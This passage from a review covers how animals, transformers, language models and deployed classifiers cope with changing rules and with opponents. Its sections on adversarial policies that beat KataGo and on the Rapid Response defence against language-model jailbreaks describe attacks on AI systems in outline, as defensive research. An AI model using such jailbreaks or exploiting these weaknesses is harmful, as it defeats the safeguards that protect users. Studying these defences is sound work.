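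After 40 generations, flies learned better about the cue that had been reliable in their environment, whether odour or colour, than about the other cue. *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a press release from the University of Minnesota, concludes that reliability over many generations determines what animals can learn. This goes further than the experiment, which shows that reliability can shape learning within 40 generations in one species. The experiment also shows that learning and inheritance are not strict alternatives, because the flies inherited a tendency to learn more easily from one type of cue than from another.

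These experiments are good evidence for the theory because the researchers controlled the reliability of experience and made their predictions in advance. But both come from the same two researchers, and nobody can re-examine the flies because the team lost its evolved populations when the laboratory shut down during the pandemic, according to the *experimental evolution of cognition* page by Dunlap's laboratory (Cognition on the Wing). At two weeks per generation, repeating the 40 generations would take about a year and a half.

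### Predictable and random temperatures

Learning, like tanning in sunlight, is a form of *phenotypic plasticity*, the ability of the same genes to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) examined how predictable and unpredictable temperatures affect the evolution of plasticity in fruit flies.

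They kept nine populations for 11 generations, three in each of these conditions:

- a constant 27 °C
- a daily cycle that rose from 21 to 33 °C and fell again, in eight steps of three hours
- the same eight temperatures in a random order, which the researchers changed every Monday

They then measured how long the flies lived and how many eggs they laid at five temperatures. They tested some flies directly from these conditions and others after two generations at 27 °C, which removed the effects of the parents' environment and left mainly genetic differences.

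In this second test, flies from the daily cycle evolved longer lives. According to the fitted model, their risk of death at any given time was about 14 per cent higher than that of flies from constant conditions after four generations, but about 24 per cent lower after ten. Flies from the random condition laid about 25 per cent fewer eggs than flies from constant conditions. In the direct test, they also had a 21 per cent higher risk of death. But Vinton and colleagues found no evidence that plasticity had evolved differently, since survival and egg-laying changed with temperature in much the same way in flies from all three conditions.

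The predictability of an environment can therefore affect evolution without making animals more flexible. This is weak evidence about learning, because the study didn't test what the flies could learn. Eleven generations may also be too few, since Dunlap and Stephens used 30 and 40. The random condition was fairly regular by Stephens's standards. The order of temperatures repeated every day for a week, so a two-week generation experienced only about two orders. An environment that stays regular for much of a lifetime and differs in the next generation is close to the kind that should favour learning, but the flies had no choice between places or foods that learning could have improved.

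### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tested similar ideas on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer can learn in two ways. *In-weights learning* stores knowledge, such as the French word for "dog", in the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *In-context learning* uses information in the prompt, such as examples or the definition of an invented word, and leaves the weights unchanged.

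Ku and colleagues compare a model's weights to genes and in-context learning to plasticity. One of their examples of plasticity is the water flea, which grows a helmet and spines only if it detects chemicals from predators. They trained small transformers on two tasks and varied how long a rule lasted and how well the prompt revealed it.

In the first task, the prompt gave ten points from a sine wave, and the network had to predict the wave's height at another point. The researchers varied the noise in the ten points and how much the wave changed from one training step to the next.

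The second task used images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a label of 0 or 1. The prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a new image of one of them, and the network had to give its label. The labels in the prompt were correct with a probability between 0.5 and 1. The true labels could also flip between training steps.

To find out which kind of learning a network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that followed a new rule and compared its answer with those of the new rule and the current training rule. The score is

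error against the training rule / sum of both errors.

Suppose the new wave has a height of 1 at some point, the training wave has a height of 0, and the network predicts 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 against the new wave and 0.64 against the training wave, so the score is 0.94. A score near 1 means the network follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

In the sine-wave task, networks relied less on the prompt as the wave became more stable, and when the wave never changed they relied on their weights however clear the prompt was. When the wave did change, clearer examples generally made them rely more on the prompt. However, the task doesn't vary stability alone. Each new wave was a weighted average of the previous wave and a random one, so more stable waves also stayed closer to the average wave. On the paper's scale from 0 (a completely new wave at every step)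 to 1, the height and position of the waves vary only a third as widely at a stability of 0.8 as at 0. A network can then do fairly well by storing the average wave.

In the character task, how much networks relied on the prompt depended mainly on how reliable its labels were, except when the true labels hardly ever changed. When the true labels were completely stable, networks shifted sharply towards relying on their weights, unless the prompt was always right. In that case they could keep relying on the prompt, since the prompt and the weights both gave the correct answer.

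### Which kind of learning comes first

The balance also shifted over the 50,000 steps of training. When character labels were stable, networks relied on the prompt at first and gradually came to rely on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this to *genetic assimilation*, in which a response that once needed a trigger becomes inherited. In an experiment by Conrad Waddington, for example, a heat shock caused some fruit flies to develop wings without cross-veins. After generations of selection, the trait appeared without the shock. The shift in the transformers differs from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new.

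In the sine-wave task, with a stability of 0.8, networks shifted the other way, relying less on the prompt at first and more later, especially if the examples were clear. Ku and colleagues suggest that a network first uses whichever method is easier to learn. Storing one typical wave is easier than working out a new one from ten points, but memorising 1,623 labels is harder than copying a label from the prompt.

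To test this, they reduced the number of characters to 100. The prompt's labels were correct 95 per cent of the time, and each true label flipped about once in 2,000 steps. If all characters come up equally often, a network labels each one about 2,600 times between flips, compared with about 160 times with 1,623 characters. As predicted, networks with 100 characters relied on their weights first and relied more on the prompt later.

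The result supports the idea that the easier method comes first, but it doesn't explain why the networks then moved away from it, even though stored labels could be right almost all the time and copying the prompt is right only 95 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the training schedule kept shrinking the weight updates, so that late in training a network could no longer store new labels after a flip and its memory became outdated. Repeating the experiment with updates that don't shrink would test this.

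The transformer results broadly agree with Stephens's model that stable rules favour stored knowledge and reliable experience favours flexibility. The exception with perfect prompts suggests that flexibility may have almost no disadvantages for a transformer, whereas it usually has some for animals. Ku and colleagues don't claim that transformers and animals work by the same mechanism.

### When the opponent is new

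Natural selection and training both favour whatever worked best on average in past environments. An opponent that has never appeared has not affected any animal's survival or any network's training errors, so neither process can have produced a defence specifically against it.

Even an opponent that has appeared may have been too rare to affect selection much. In the example with two plants, suppose that in one generation in 100, an enemy lets the learners eat normally for three meals and then poisons whichever plant they choose. The learners' average falls only from 8.5 edible meals to 8.43, still far above the 5 that the fixed response gets. Selection on this average would keep favouring the learners, even though the enemy can exploit them whenever it returns.

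None of the transformers faced an opponent. The labels in their prompts were at worst random, so following the prompt during training was never worse than guessing. If someone then gave only false labels, a network that followed the prompt would be wrong every time. Training on mostly false labels could teach a network to reverse them, but an opponent who knew this could give true labels instead.

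A network that answers from its weights is safe from false labels, but it also ignores true labels that show the rule has changed. Plasticity in animals has a similar weakness. If a predator stopped releasing the chemicals that water fleas detect, the fleas would not grow their helmets in response to it.

Selection can produce a defence if the threat lasts for many generations, as the flies' preference for limonene suggests. It can also favour randomness. Burnham and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Beaumont and others in which conditions repeatedly favoured new forms of a bacterium. Some populations evolved to produce different forms at random, a strategy biologists call *bet-hedging*. Like flipping a coin in matching pennies, this strategy works without predicting what will come next.

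## Controlled tests of artificial agents under shift and attack

Training on changing data can gradually damage a neural network's ability to learn. After a long series of tasks, a network often learns the next one less well than a new network would. This *loss of plasticity* differs from forgetting, which affects old tasks. Detecting a change in the rule doesn't solve the problem, because the network may still be unable to learn the new rule.

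### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used photographs of 1,000 types of object, which can be paired in about half a million ways. Each task was to tell the two types in one pair apart, such as cats and houses. They trained a network on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 new ones, and then moved on to another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

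The networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, those trained with standard methods were at best slightly more accurate than a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and some were less accurate.

In another experiment, a network learned to classify five types of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a new network trained on the same images. The old network did better at first, because it could build on its earlier training. After 40 types it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

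They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The data still changed in this version, because what the robot experienced depended on how it walked.

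Inside these networks, many of the *units*, the neuron-like elements that combine signals and pass them on, had become inactive or had come to duplicate one another. Dohare and colleagues therefore proposed *continual backpropagation*, which adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. Score each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates.
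2. From time to time, replace the unit with the lowest score. Give the new unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already predicts.
3. Protect the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of updates, because its score also starts at zero.

In the experiment with 100 types of image, the method replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. The method also kept its accuracy over 5,000 of the tasks with pairs. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked well on the pairs too. For the robot, combining the two methods gave the best results.

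### Disagreement about causes and remedies

Several things go wrong in a network that has lost plasticity, and researchers disagree about which of them matter. *SingularClip* (2026) describes three: units become inactive, the training algorithm's running average of past corrections can point the wrong way after a change, and the weights grow, which can slow learning. In many modern networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so only their direction matters. When the weights are twice as large, a correction of a given size turns them through only about half the angle.

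Each of these problems has a remedy. *FIRE* (2026) reinitialises weights, *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) scales them down, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the effective learning rate after it has fallen.

The advice is inconsistent, however. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worsened the loss of plasticity, but several other papers recommend it. Penalties on large weights helped in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, but according to *AltNet* (2025) they sometimes make a network's internal representations less varied. The same paper says that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, which makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has kept its plasticity.

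Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the standard tests exaggerate loss of plasticity because their tasks change abruptly, while real change is often slower. The word "sick", for example, has come to mean "cool" while keeping its older meaning. In one experiment, a network memorised random labels for images of digits, and each new task replaced all the labels. Accuracy on the training images fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When the labels changed in 50 small steps between tasks instead of all at once, accuracy stayed close to perfect. Changing them in two large steps helped much less.

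They compare training to a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. If the landscape shifts slightly, the ball stays in the same valley and can roll to the new lowest point. After a sudden shift, the ball may be stuck in a much worse valley. Liu and Mou prove that a network can follow the lowest point through any number of small shifts, as long as the valley is smooth and bowl-shaped around that point.

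They also suggest softening abrupt changes by training on a mixture of old and new data, with a growing share of the new. This worked at least as well as most of the remedies they tested, but those remedies were unreliable. L2 regularisation preserved a large image network's ability to learn but did almost nothing for a smaller one, and resetting inactive units did poorly on language tasks. A learner trained on the mixture performs badly on the new task until the transition is over, which could be a serious drawback if the change is already complete.

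Abrupt changes are only part of the explanation. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in sequence, using 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

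At first, practice in other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it less well. The decline started after one cycle for the two smallest models and after seven for a model with 83 million parameters. Outdated running averages in the training algorithm can't have caused the decline, because the researchers reset them for each new language. Models trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so the loss can happen without any change of task.

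These results are compatible with those of Liu and Mou if abrupt changes speed up a loss that would happen anyway. The effects in the language models were also much milder than a collapse to guessing. More training at first improved the largest model by only a little over 1.5 per cent on the researchers' measure, and its performance later declined from that level.

Larger models lose plasticity later, but the delay grows more slowly than model size. If it grew with the square root of size, for example, a model 100 times larger would keep its plasticity only ten times as long. Leading language models are far larger than any in this experiment, so applying the trend to them requires a long extrapolation.

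Developers usually avoid the problem by training a network once, freezing its weights, and later training a new one on the old and new data together. A frozen language model can still adapt through in-context learning.

### Language models in a drifting bandit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested how well language models balance exploration and exploitation in bandit problems. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same tasks people had done in earlier experiments. The prompt for each round listed the model's past choices and payoffs.

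The stable task had two options and ten rounds. People and models did about equally well, and the differences in regret were about as large as the loss from a single bad choice.

The changing task had four options and 300 rounds. The average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted at random while tending to return to 50. On average, the option that starts at 80 falls to 65 in about 42 rounds. With this amount of drift and noise, the Kalman filter's learning rate for an option tried in every round settles at about one half, so old payoffs soon have little effect on its estimate.

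The 31 people had the lowest regret. The models did much worse when they answered immediately, and better when they reasoned first. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the human level and did better than three standard bandit algorithms, including UCB and Thompson sampling. The usual guarantees for those algorithms assume stationary payoffs, so outperforming them here is a weak test.

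The models' tendency to choose the option with the best record peaked near round 50, as it did for UCB. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models committed too early, as if payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only after strong evidence of change. People chose the apparent best option at a steadier rate. They also tended to try options because they were uncertain about them, which lets a learner discover that a neglected option has improved. The models almost never explored this way in the changing task, even with reasoning, although some did so as much as people in the stable task.

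These conclusions about strategy depend on a statistical model designed for people, which may describe a language model's choices less well. The regret figures don't depend on it, but each version of a model played the changing task only 15 times. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which studies how rigidly language models choose between two options, still lists changing bandits and repeated trust games as future work.

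### Misleading teammates

There is less evidence on whether a language model can recognise a partner that is exploiting it. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) had five models play the investor in a ten-round trust game. The partner followed fixed rules, so the game tests how models respond to particular patterns of repayment, but not how they would perform against a partner that learns from their choices.

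*Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closer. People and language models had to decide how much influence each member of a team should have, and in some games one member misled the others. DeepSeek-R1 did better at this task than the people and the other models. But deception significantly harmed both human teams and models. The models that reasoned step by step, including DeepSeek-R1, were the most vulnerable, although reasoning had helped in the drifting bandit.

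### Nudges

A choice can also be steered by the way someone presents it, without any lies. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 language models with people in a game about choosing a basket of prizes. The contents were hidden, and players could pay a few points to reveal one item at a time. The game included three kinds of *nudge*, a change in how options appear that leaves the player free to choose any of them:

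- a default basket, which a simple rule had selected and which was good on average
- a suggested basket, chosen at random, with one of its valuable items already visible
- a discount on revealing items of one type, which was useful only if that type was worth a lot

The table shows how often players followed a nudge. The last column covers only the models that were clearly more sensitive than people.

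| Nudge | People (per cent) | More sensitive models (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88 | 94–100 |
| Suggestion after a first choice | 25 | 42–77 |
| Discount on a less valuable type | 57 | 83–100 |

Following every default did not hurt the models' scores. With a default, people's average rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. With random suggestions, people scored 171 to 174, while most models scored between 137 and 166. Several models accepted the default every time and would probably have accepted a bad one too, so the scores with defaults alone don't show that the models chose as well as people.

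The strongest models with reasoning, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of the three nudges, but this result depended on how much they reasoned. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99 per cent of defaults and 64 per cent of the suggestions made before its first choice, while people accepted 35 per cent of those suggestions. With medium reasoning, it accepted defaults less often than people did, but each decision cost about 100 times as much. More reasoning didn't always help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the misleading discount more often with medium reasoning than with a small amount.

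In Ortega and Legg's terms, the game was indifferent, because nobody chose the nudges to exploit a particular player. It measures a weakness that an opponent could use, but not how much an opponent could gain from it. Cherep and colleagues caution that the game is artificial, so the effects may be larger or smaller on real websites. Shopping agents are an obvious case to test, since sellers decide what they see.

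### Superhuman Go programs

The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the best programs play far better than any human, so Go might seem to be the easiest setting in which to build an agent that can withstand an opponent. These programs learn mostly by *self-play*, playing millions of games against themselves.

In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reported that a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, won nearly all its games. It usually won by exploiting KataGo's poor judgement of whether ring-shaped groups of stones are safe. Amateurs easily learn to judge such groups correctly.

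Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

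All three defences failed against newly trained opponents. The table shows how often opponents won, depending on how many positions KataGo examined before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 or more positions.

| Version of KataGo | Positions per move | Opponent's wins (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 96 |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72 |
| December 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 65 |
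| May 2024, with added positions | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42 |

The defences worked against the opponents that KataGo had trained on. The original opponent never beat the version with added positions. But after further training, which used only 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence, it won up to 92 per cent of games. In the arms race, KataGo learned to beat each opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, and it kept its defences against earlier opponents because its training data still included games against them. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power KataGo had used, then won the 81 per cent of games shown in the table.

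Most of the new opponents again exploited ring-shaped groups, which differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea. One opponent found an unrelated weakness and won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, although it won less often when KataGo examined more positions.

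The vision transformer played at a professional level but had the same weakness with rings, so the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. If a program misjudges some type of position and its only opponent is a copy of itself, the copy misjudges it too, and neither is likely to create such positions. The program then seldom loses a game because of the error, so training does little to correct it.

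KataGo loses because it makes a mistake, and an opponent that has found the mistake can use it again because KataGo's network stays the same from game to game. Choosing moves at random would not solve the problem, although it does in matching pennies. Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player could always make the same moves and still get the best result the rules allow.

The defences gave some protection, since opponents won less often against the later versions when those versions examined many positions. The newest version in the study dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well versions released since then resist attack. More generally, defences that succeed against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

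### Rapid response

A defender who can't prevent every attack can try to learn quickly from the first few. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea on *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to produce harmful answers it would normally refuse. Their approach treats a new kind of attack much like a change point, in that the defender has to detect it and then update. It works as follows:

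1. Monitor the model's answers and identify an attack that has succeeded.
2. Use another language model to write many similar examples, about 1,000 for each kind of attack.
3. Use these examples, together with ordinary harmless requests, to update a filter that checks inputs before they reach the model.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing the third step, on three language models and six kinds of attack. Retraining the filter worked best. Given one example of each kind of attack, this method reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. A filter that searched for text patterns also did well on the original kinds but much less well on variants. Generating more examples helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them made less difference.

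A filter could also stop attacks by refusing nearly everything. All five methods refused more harmless requests than before, but the increase was very small for the retrained filter. The test may slightly understate that increase, because the filter was trained on harmless requests from the same collection as those in the test.

The tests showed that the filter can generalise from one example, whereas KataGo struggled to generalise from many. Because they used fixed sets of attacks and variants, they don't show whether the filter would withstand attackers who keep trying after each update. Repeated updates might still be worthwhile if getting past each one takes more resources than making it, but in Go it took fewer.

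The benefit also depends on how soon the defender notices an attack. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts with a new method that works 40 per cent of the time, and that an update makes it 15 times less successful. If the update comes after 10 attempts, about 30 attempts succeed, compared with 400 without any update. If it comes after 500 attempts, about 213 succeed. A filter that reduced the success rate by a factor of 240 would only lower this to about 201, because about 200 attempts would already have succeeded before the update.

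Rapid response therefore suits attacks that do harm through repetition, such as large-scale fraud. It is a poor defence when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because the defender learns from attacks that have already worked.

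## Machine learning systems in use against drift and evasion

In controlled tests, researchers decide when the rules change and who attacks, whereas the operator of a spam filter or malware detector sees only that the system is making more mistakes and has to work out why.

### Two sources of concept drift

In machine learning, *concept drift* means a change over time in the process that generates the data. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) limits the term to changes that nobody could foresee, so the return of hot weather each summer doesn't count.

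*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *performative drift*, which a system's own predictions cause, from *intrinsic drift*, which has other causes. The news coverage that led to errors in Google Flu Trends caused intrinsic drift. Performative drift can reinforce a prediction, as when a lender approves one type of application and then receives more like it. It can also defeat a prediction, as when fraudsters abandon a method that a filter blocks.

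Android malware shows both kinds of drift. *DRMD* (2025) explains that developers of harmless apps, or goodware, keep adding features, while malware authors try to imitate goodware and escape detection. Attackers also modify malware to give it new functions, as Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues note in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026).

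### Why shuffled tests mislead

Researchers used to test malware detectors mainly by shuffling. They divided a collection of apps at random into ten parts, trained the detector on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, compared this method with tests in time order, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. A tenth of the apps were malware. The table shows the results for two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid:

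| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The scores are *F1 scores*, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

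In the last test, Drebin had an average precision of 0.75 and an average recall of 0.48, so it missed about half of the malware.

Shuffling inflates the scores because malware comes in families of similar programs. If a new family appears in 2016, shuffling puts some of its members in the training data, and the detector then easily recognises the others. A detector in use in 2015 could not have been trained on any of them.

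Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for testing Android malware detectors realistically. One is that every training app must be older than every test app. Another is that the malware and goodware in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for functions that earlier versions of Android didn't have.

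The third rule is that the test must contain a realistic share of malware. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the data in time order. But a detector that labeled every app as malware would score 0.95 in that test, and only 0.18 if malware made up a realistic 10% of the apps.

Shuffled tests can also lead people to choose the wrong detector. A third detector, based on deep learning, did about as well as Drebin in the shuffled test. When the test followed time order, Drebin did better for the first few months, but the deep-learning detector had the higher average over two years, at 0.64.

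Newer data show a similar decline. For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. One standard method, which uses features of the apps' code and declared permissions, had an average F1 score of 0.92 on apps from the same period as its training data, 0.40 on somewhat later apps and 0.36 on much later ones. The results varied greatly between tests, so these averages are a poor guide to how long a particular detector will stay accurate.

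The same method's ability to rank apps by risk declined less than its F1 score. The chance that it rated a random malware app as more suspicious than a random harmless one fell from 98 per cent to 82 and 84 per cent. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from a cut-off that no longer suits the data, which is easier to fix than a detector that no longer distinguishes malware from harmless apps well.

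Both studies took their labels from antivirus products. They labeled an app malware if at least four products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. Malware that no product flagged was therefore labeled harmless, so the studies can't measure the most successful evasion.

### Retraining with few labels

An operator can slow the decline by retraining, but this requires someone to find out which new apps are malware. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store, while an average company can check about 80 by hand.

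Pendlebury and colleagues updated Drebin and MaMaDroid every month with different numbers of labels. When they labelled only some of the apps, they chose those about which the detector was least certain. The last two columns give the average F1 score over two years:

| Share of apps labelled | Labels needed | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1 per cent | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
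| 5 per cent | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25 per cent | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

At 80 apps a day, labelling 1 per cent takes about nine days and gives Drebin more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the test period. Even with every app labelled, Drebin doesn't get back to the 0.91 it scored in the shuffled test. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, also concludes that detectors may perform unevenly over time despite retraining.

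Checking only the apps a detector is least certain about misses malware that imitates goodware well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless. A related result suggests that confidence is an unreliable guide. When Pendlebury and colleagues let the detectors set uncertain apps aside instead of classifying them, Drebin's score on the remaining apps rose to 0.72, but MaMaDroid's fell from 0.32 to 0.28. *CITADEL* (2025) adds that malware often changes abruptly, which makes it harder for methods that expect gradual change to choose the right apps to label.

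Operators must also decide when to retrain. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm. They ran 400 experiments in which models had to identify the family of malware samples, using four types of model and 20 combinations of families. Their best detector draws a boundary around most of the earlier samples and triggers retraining when the ratio of new samples outside the boundary to those inside it changes enough. Models retrained this way were much more accurate than those never retrained. They were only slightly less accurate than those retrained at regular intervals, and they were retrained far less often.

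The detector needs no labels, which is a large advantage here. But it measures only whether new samples look different from old ones, so it could miss malware disguised as something familiar.

### Filtering as a game

Spam filtering is an older example of the same problem. Fawcett observed in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers generally treated spam as a static problem of sorting texts. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues offered an alternative in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), objecting that nearly all methods assumed the data did not depend on what the data miner did.

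Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and a spammer. If a filter blocks the word "Viagra", for example, the spammer can misspell it. A filter designer who foresees this can work out which messages the spammer would disguise, and how, and block the disguised versions too. Dalvi and colleagues computed the best filter against a spammer who responds optimally, and in their experiments it did much better than a filter trained in the usual way.

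In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) criticised the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. They studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer the filter and who lose something with each change they make to a message.

*Strategic classification* applies similar reasoning to people who want a favourable decision and may not be hostile. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people with at most two credit cards. Closing a card costs an applicant 100, and getting the loan is worth 250. If the bank sets the limit at two, people with three or four cards will close one or two to qualify. If closing a card doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, the bank is lending to people it meant to reject.

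The bank can anticipate this by allowing no cards at all. Then only people who start with two or fewer find it worthwhile to qualify, which is the group the bank wanted. But for the bank to be this accurate, people with one or two cards have to close them, even though they were already in that group.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change the data they are used to predict. The theory covers strategic classification and also cases in which nobody is trying to influence the model. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

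Let D(θ) be the data that result from using model θ. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that θ* itself produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ*).

Retraining on those data would just give the same model again.

Suppose a bank predicts one default rate for a group of borrowers, and the actual rate is

0.10 + 0.5 × predicted rate.

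If the bank starts by predicting a default rate of 0, the actual rate is 0.10. It retrains and predicts 0.10, which raises the actual rate to 0.15. Further retraining gives predictions of 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, and each step halves the distance to 0.20. At 0.20 the prediction matches the default rate it produces, so the model is stable.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. When the bank predicts 0.20, the average squared error for a single borrower is 0.16. If it always predicted 0, a tenth of the borrowers would default and the average squared error would be 0.10. Predicting 0 understates the default rate, but it leads fewer borrowers to default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

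Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The exact condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For squared error and a single prediction, γ and β are equal. Retraining therefore converges if raising the prediction by one percentage point moves the actual rate by less than one point. In the bank example, it moves by half a point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails.

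Another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how retraining can fail. Applied to fraud, the task is to predict what share will come through card payments rather than bank transfers. If the prediction is below one half, the operator watches transfers and all the fraudsters use cards. Otherwise, the operator watches cards and all the fraudsters use transfers. If the first prediction is 1, the operator sees no card fraud and retrains the model to predict 0. All the fraud then comes through cards, so the next prediction is 1 again, and the cycle never ends. The operator is making the same mistake as a player in matching pennies who always guesses that the opponent will repeat their last move.

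Retraining on older data as well can sometimes reduce these swings. Suppose the actual rate is 0.9 minus 1.2 times the prediction. If the first prediction is 0.50, retraining on only the latest data gives predictions of 0.30, 0.54, 0.25 and 0.60, and the swings keep growing. If the operator instead averages the two latest data sets from the second retraining on, the predictions after 0.30 are 0.42, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.40, and gradually settle at about 0.41. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier retrainings leads to a stable model in a broader class of problems than using only the latest data does. With intrinsic drift, by contrast, old data tend to make a model outdated.

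The theory of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This excludes intrinsic drift and fraudsters who invent a new method while the model stays the same. Their test used real credit records but simulated the applicants' responses.

### Does the change follow the filter's updates?

An operator might be able to recognise evasion by its timing. Spammers who respond to a filter should change their methods soon after each update, while intrinsic drift should be unrelated to when the updates happen.

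Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, come closest to checking this in the field. They ran six versions of the free spam filter SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Each version had new rules for detecting particular tricks. For every version except the newest, these rules matched fewer messages after its release. The January 2007 version detected more than 65 per cent of the spam from 2006, the highest share of the six, but less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007.

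Individual tricks varied more. The table shows what percentage of spam used each one before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it:

| Trick | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23 | 4 |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13 | 1 |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1 | 5 |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tricks and rely on them less. This is plausible, but the fact that tricks decline after developers write rules against them is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time. If the popularity of tricks rises and falls for other reasons, many will be near their peak at that point and will decline anyway. The study did not compare them with equally common tricks that the filter ignored.

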